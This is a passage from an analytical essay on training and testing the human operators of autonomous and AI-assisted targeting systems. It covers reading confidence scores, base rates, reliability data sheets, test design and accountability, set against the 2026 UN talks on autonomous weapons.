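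The draft applies to weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human stepping in. It does not cover software that only recommends targets to a person, although the operators of such software need the same training. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained in September 2026 that the definition depends on what a system can do. A weapon that could fire by itself would therefore probably count even if its crew approved every shot.

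The wording on training changed late in the talks. On 2 September, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Britain proposed that training should cover everyone in the responsible chain of command and control, "in particular" those operating the weapons. That would include the officers who approve attacks. The next day the chair presented a revised draft and explained that understanding is difficult to ensure. In the United Nations transcript of that session, the new wording is only "can be understood". A state could meet this standard by issuing a clear manual, even if nobody read it. Armies can test whether people understand, so the difficulty is a poor reason to require only a clear manual.

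The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, its chair told a preparatory meeting (transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Türkiye recorded its view that the agreed elements create no new legal obligations. At the review conference in November, states gave themselves two years to develop an instrument but left open whether it would be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). About 100 states had wanted binding rules, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). Because the instrument may not be ready until 2028, an army that wants trained operators before then will have to write its own course.

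Operator training will also need test results. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) defends the requirement to test weapons in "realistic and variable operational environments". Such tests could supply the reliability tables that operators lack. The paper makes no proposals about training operators.

### Six lessons and their drills

The operator inferred, "The screen shows 0.95, so there is a 95 percent chance that this is a target I may attack." Each of the four premises behind this inference leads to at least one lesson.

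| Sentence to remember | Mistake it should prevent | Support |
|---|---|---|
| A score ranks outputs until testing shows what it is worth. | Reading 0.95 as 95 percent | Measurements of models, and experiments on practice with feedback |
| Ask for the reliability table for these conditions and this version. | Using desert results in snow, or old results after an update | Measurements of models, but only reasoning about people |
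| A high score does not show that the scene is familiar. | Trusting 0.95 on a strange object or a decoy | Measurements of models, and mixed results from lessons |
| Count how rare targets are. | Taking the hit rate for the chance that an alert is real | Arithmetic, and experiments with written problems |
| The label is not the legal judgement. | Attacking a protected truck because the label "truck" is correct | Law and past cases, no experiment |
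| Repeated scores are not independent witnesses. | Counting three frames from one camera as three confirmations | Arithmetic, and experiments on how people use agreement, but none on teaching this |

The instructor can teach the lesson on ranking with decks of cards. Each card shows a recorded detection and its score on the front and the true object on the back. A deck has 20 cards scored about 0.9 and 20 scored about 0.6, all from one detector. Trainees write down how many in each group they expect to be right, then turn the cards over. In one deck, 18 of the high-scoring cards and 12 of the low-scoring ones are right. In a deck from another detector, 12 and 7 are right. High-scoring cards are right more often in both decks, but only in the first are 90 percent of the cards scored about 0.9 right. In a third deck, high-scoring cards are right no more often than low-scoring ones, which shows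 trainees that even the ranking needs testing. This drill has the best experimental support because it resembles the practice in the coloured-dots study.

Asking for the right table is a habit, so the drill can be short. The trainee has a data sheet for one version of the software, and the instructor plays an impatient commander who wants to know how far to trust a label. The commander asks first about a forest by day, which the sheet covers, then about the same forest after last night's software update, and then about snow. The correct answer to the last two is "not tested", and the trainee has to give it even when the commander asks again for a number. Nobody seems to have measured whether operators who ask for the table make better decisions. But a figure from the table is probably more useful than a bare warning, which can make people reject good advice.

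To teach trainees about unfamiliar scenes, the instructor first shows them a picture without the score. Trainees write down whatever differs from the conditions on the data sheet, such as snow, a new camera angle or a vehicle that matches none of the labels. Then they see the score, decide whether to accept the label, and learn what the object was. The pictures should include a harvester labelled "missile launcher 0.93" and a decoy, but also several launchers in snow that the software labelled correctly. Without those, a trainee could get every answer right by rejecting anything strange. Since short tutorials mainly helped people who were already good at the task, instructors should combine this drill with ordinary practice in recognising vehicles.

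Trainees should work out the effect of rarity with pencil and paper. Suppose an area holds 2,000 vehicles, 20 of them launchers, and the software finds 90 percent of launchers and wrongly flags 2 percent of everything else. Trainees calculate that it will flag 18 launchers and about 40 other vehicles, so about three alerts in ten are real. The instructor then announces that a missile brigade has moved in and that 200 of the area's 2,000 vehicles are now launchers. The same software will flag 180 launchers and 36 other vehicles, so five alerts in six are real. Trainees should work through both cases, because someone who learns only that alerts are usually false will be dangerously slow to react when the brigade arrives.

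In the drill on law, the instructor starts by telling trainees that every label is correct. Trainees get 20 folders, each with a picture of a truck or building and a score of 0.98. They must decide what else they need to know before recommending an attack, and the instructor gives them only what they ask for. One truck belongs to a farmer who bought it from the army last year. One building's entry in the target database is ten years old, and trainees who ask about the entry's age can get a recent photograph of a playground. The lesson that a correct label does not make something a lawful target follows from the law and needs no experiment to support it, but an experiment could show that the folders teach it badly.

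In the last lesson, trainees read a log and count the independent sources. A detector has labelled the same vehicle a launcher in three frames, a language model has written "launcher identified" in its summary, and an analyst who saw the label before the picture agrees. These five entries are, for practical purposes, one source. If a radar in another unit then traces a missile launch to the same road, the log has two sources. Trainees often want to count the analyst as a partly separate source, and they may be right if the analyst noticed something in the picture that the software doesn't use, so the instructor should ask what it was.

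### A one-page data sheet

Trainees can look up a reliability table only if someone has made one, so each system should come with a single page that an operator can keep beside the screen. Every entry in this example is invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Software and sensor | Version 12.3, drone camera, daylight |
| Labels | Missile launcher, fuel truck, crane, other vehicle |
| What counts as right | Correct label, with a box overlap of at least 0.5 |
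| Threshold | 0.30, the brigade commander's choice of 6 May |
| Corrections already in the score | Temperature scaling, but nothing for rarity |
| Known mistakes | Labels some tanker trucks as launchers, misses launchers under nets |
| Not tested | Snow, fog, night, decoys |
| Valid until | 1 September, or any change of software, sensor or threshold |

Below this comes the test record for the label that matters most:

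| "Missile launcher" | Desert | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Right, of outputs scored 0.90 to 1.00 | 171 of 180 | 42 of 60 |
| Right, of outputs scored 0.70 to 0.89 | 88 of 110 | 22 of 40 |
| Right, of outputs scored 0.30 to 0.69 | 45 of 90 | 9 of 45 |
| Launchers with no such box | 16 of 320 | 37 of 110 |
| Other vehicles in the test | 1,600 | 1,200 |

An operator in the forest who sees "missile launcher 0.95" can check the forest column and find that 42 of 60 such labels (70 percent) were right. With only 60 cases, the true share could easily be 12 points higher or lower. The column also shows that the software missed a third of the launchers in the forest, so an empty screen there is much weaker evidence that no launcher is present than it is in the desert.

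The sheet gives counts because no one could correct for rarity from percentages alone. In the desert test, 171 of the 320 launchers scored 0.90 or more, and so did 9 of the 1,600 other vehicles. On a desert road with 50 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, those rates would put about 27 launchers and 56 other vehicles in the top band. Only about a third of the labels in that band would be right, compared with 95 percent in the test. Because the test had only nine such errors, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 20 to 50 percent.

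An intelligence officer should add a separate, dated slip with the local estimate of how many vehicles are launchers, because the estimate may change every week. The developers and testers will be tempted to leave the "not tested" row short, but it is the most useful row on the page because it shows when the other numbers do not apply.

### What the console operator and the approving officer each need

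Console operators see the image and can notice that it is snowing or that an object labeled "launcher" has a harvester's wheels. Most of their practice should therefore be with images, particularly unfamiliar ones. They also need to know the confidence threshold, what an empty screen means at that threshold, and how to report an output without changing it.

An approving officer may never see the picture, only a message such as "Launcher confirmed, high confidence, three detections." Each part of that message leaves out something the officer needs. A better message would be "Launcher 0.95, forest by day, where 42 of 60 such labels were right in testing. One camera, three frames. About 4,000 vehicles searched. Nobody has seen it move or fire." This takes perhaps ten seconds longer to read aloud.

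Officers who approve attacks need the lessons on rarity, independent sources and law more than practice in spotting launchers. They should also practise sending back messages that lack information they need. An exercise could give an officer 30 messages, some missing an item that would change the decision, and count how often the officer approves an attack without asking for the missing item. Some of the others should be complete and describe lawful targets, because otherwise an officer could get full marks by querying everything.

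If an army trained only its console operators, the person with the most authority would know the least about the confidence score. Britain's proposed wording in Geneva avoided this by naming the whole chain of command first.

### Designing the test

The test should show what operators do with the model's outputs, so it has to use recorded images of objects whose identity the testers already know. A questionnaire would show only whether operators can define calibration.

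Suppose each operator judges 100 outputs, of which 60 are right and 40 are wrong. The software would usually be wrong less often, but testers need enough wrong outputs to measure how the operator handles them. If there were only five, an operator who accepted one would have accepted 20 percent of them, and that figure would be almost meaningless.

Operator A accepts 54 of the 60 right outputs and 10 of the 40 wrong ones, or 90 percent and 25 percent. The testers should report both figures, because a single score can hide the difference between two people:

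| Operator | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 of 60 (90%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | 84 |
| B | 48 of 60 (80%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 84 |
| C, who accepts everything | 60 of 60 (100%) | 40 of 40 (100%) | 60 |

A and B each make 84 correct decisions. A is probably the better operator for choosing which vehicles deserve a closer look, because A forwards more of the real launchers, but B is much better for approving an attack. C would look excellent in any test that contained only correct outputs.

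The testers should also separate familiar scenes from unfamiliar ones. Operator A's results might divide like this:

| Operator A | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scenes | 39 of 40 (98%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Unfamiliar scenes | 15 of 20 (75%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| All | 54 of 60 (90%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

A gap as wide as that between 1 in 20 and 9 in 20 would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. This operator reads scores well in the conditions the software was trained on but has not learned that high scores can also appear in other conditions. More practice on desert images would waste time.

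Testers can use a trick to measure how much the score itself sways trainees. They show the whole class the same picture, from a kind of scene in which the model hasn't been tested, but print 0.60 beside the box for half the class and 0.95 for the other half. Nobody knows how often labels with either score are correct in that kind of scene, so the two halves should accept the label about equally often. If 40 percent accept it at 0.60 and 80 percent at 0.95, the class is still reading the score as a probability. The instructor has to explain the trick afterwards, or trainees will stop believing the displays they practise on.

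Testers should measure operators' beliefs separately from their actions. For ten of the outputs, operators also answer "Of 100 boxes like this one, in these conditions, how many would be right?" An operator who answers 70 in the forest has used the data sheet. If the same operator then accepts every box, the lesson on scores has worked but something else has gone wrong. Perhaps the operator believes that someone further up will catch the errors.

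Some scenes should contain a launcher or a person with no box around it, to test whether operators still search outside the boxes. Operators should also be able to answer "look again", as they usually can at work. The testers would count those answers separately and deduct the time each one takes, because otherwise "look again" would always be the safest answer.

The pace of the test should be based on logs of real shifts. Part of the test can run at the usual speed and part at the fastest speed on record. According to United Nations records, Ukraine's delegate argued in Geneva that simulations have to reproduce the actual circumstances of use. The delegate was speaking about weapons, but a test of people needs the same realism. Britain suggested simulating only "when necessary". Simulation will usually be necessary for testing operators, because so few strikes are followed by a reliable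 account of what the object was.

A session in which 40 per cent of outputs are wrong will also keep operators unusually alert. A second, longer session should therefore copy an ordinary shift, with perhaps 400 outputs, 12 of them wrong. Twelve wrong outputs are too few to assess one operator reliably, but a class of 20 would face 240 in total, enough to show whether the class as a whole stops checking after the first hour.

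If a commander wants to be 95 percent sure that an operator accepts fewer than one in ten wrong outputs, the operator has to reject 29 wrong outputs in a row, or 45 of 46. Operator B accepted 4 of 40 wrong outputs, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 4 to 23 percent. Testers who can't get more images should report that range instead of a pass.

### When to test again

The conditions that make the data sheet expire can also determine when to retest operators. They should be retested after a change of software version, sensor, display, threshold or region, because any of these can change what a score means. Under the expert group's December draft, states should conduct a legal review of any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. An army could also retest its operators after any such modification.

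Operators need not repeat the whole course when the model is updated. The testers can run the old and new versions on 1,000 archived images and pick out those where the labels differ. If there are 60, they show operators 40 of them, beginning with those that the old version labeled correctly and the new one mislabels. Passing shows that an operator has noticed what changed, and anyone who fails can study the remaining 20.

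No one knows how long the effects of training last when nothing changes. An army could find out with its first few classes by retesting a third of the students after one month, a third after three and a third after six. Each student would take only one retest, so practice on an earlier one could not mask forgetting. Until the results are available, any fixed interval for retesting is a guess, and three months would be a cautious one.

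### Objections

Many operators have no time to consult a reliability table, let alone count vehicles. According to a United Nations transcript of the September talks, Singapore's delegate described air defence against threats that arrive within seconds, and doubted that a human could intervene meaningfully in that time.

Most of the work can happen before the shift, though. If the data sheet shows that the software has never been tested in snow, the unit can decide that morning to treat every launcher label in snow as "unidentified", so the operator has only one rule to remember. If there is no time for a person to judge an output, training that person to read scores protects nobody. The officer who decides whether to switch the system to automatic fire in that place needs the training instead, because that is then the main decision.

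People who learn how software fails may also start rejecting its correct outputs, as has happened in experiments. Suppose that after a course Operator A accepts 42 of the 60 correct outputs and 8 of the 40 wrong ones. The operator's correct decisions have fallen from 84 to 74, so the course appears to have failed.

Whether the change is an improvement depends on the job. For an attack, accepting a wrong label might be 50 times as bad as rejecting a right one, in which case the total penalty fell from 506 to 418. For warnings of incoming drones, rejecting a real warning might be 20 times as bad as accepting a false one, in which case the penalty rose from 130 to 368. A course for air-defence crews therefore needs plenty of cases where the software was right and the trainee's doubts were wrong. For people who approve strikes, some extra caution is worthwhile, as long as the labels they reject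 are actually checked again.

The objection about blame is the hardest to answer, because once an operator has passed a course on the limits of confidence scores, the developer and the commander who ordered the software into use can both say that the operator knew them. The expert group's draft states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", but this does not stop people from transferring it to a low-ranking operator. During the September debate, Ukraine raised the idea of adding accountability for development and acquisition as well as use, but thought that the paragraph on legal reviews already covered it.

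Signatures on the data sheet would show who is responsible for each part of it. The developer would sign for the list of labels, the testers for the reliability table, the commander for the threshold, and the intelligence officer for the estimate of how common targets are. Console operators would sign only to confirm that they had read the sheet and passed the test. If the reliability table has no results for snow and the unit fights in snow, the person who sent it there with that software would have to explain why. The sheet may be classified, but military investigators could still read it.

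The test results also protect the operator, provided the army keeps them. Suppose an operator accepts a wrong label in unfamiliar terrain and people die. If trained operators accepted 45 percent of wrong labels in such scenes in tests, the mistake was ordinary, and the commander had that figure before the shift began. An army that trains its operators but never tests them has no such figure, which makes it much easier to blame the operator.
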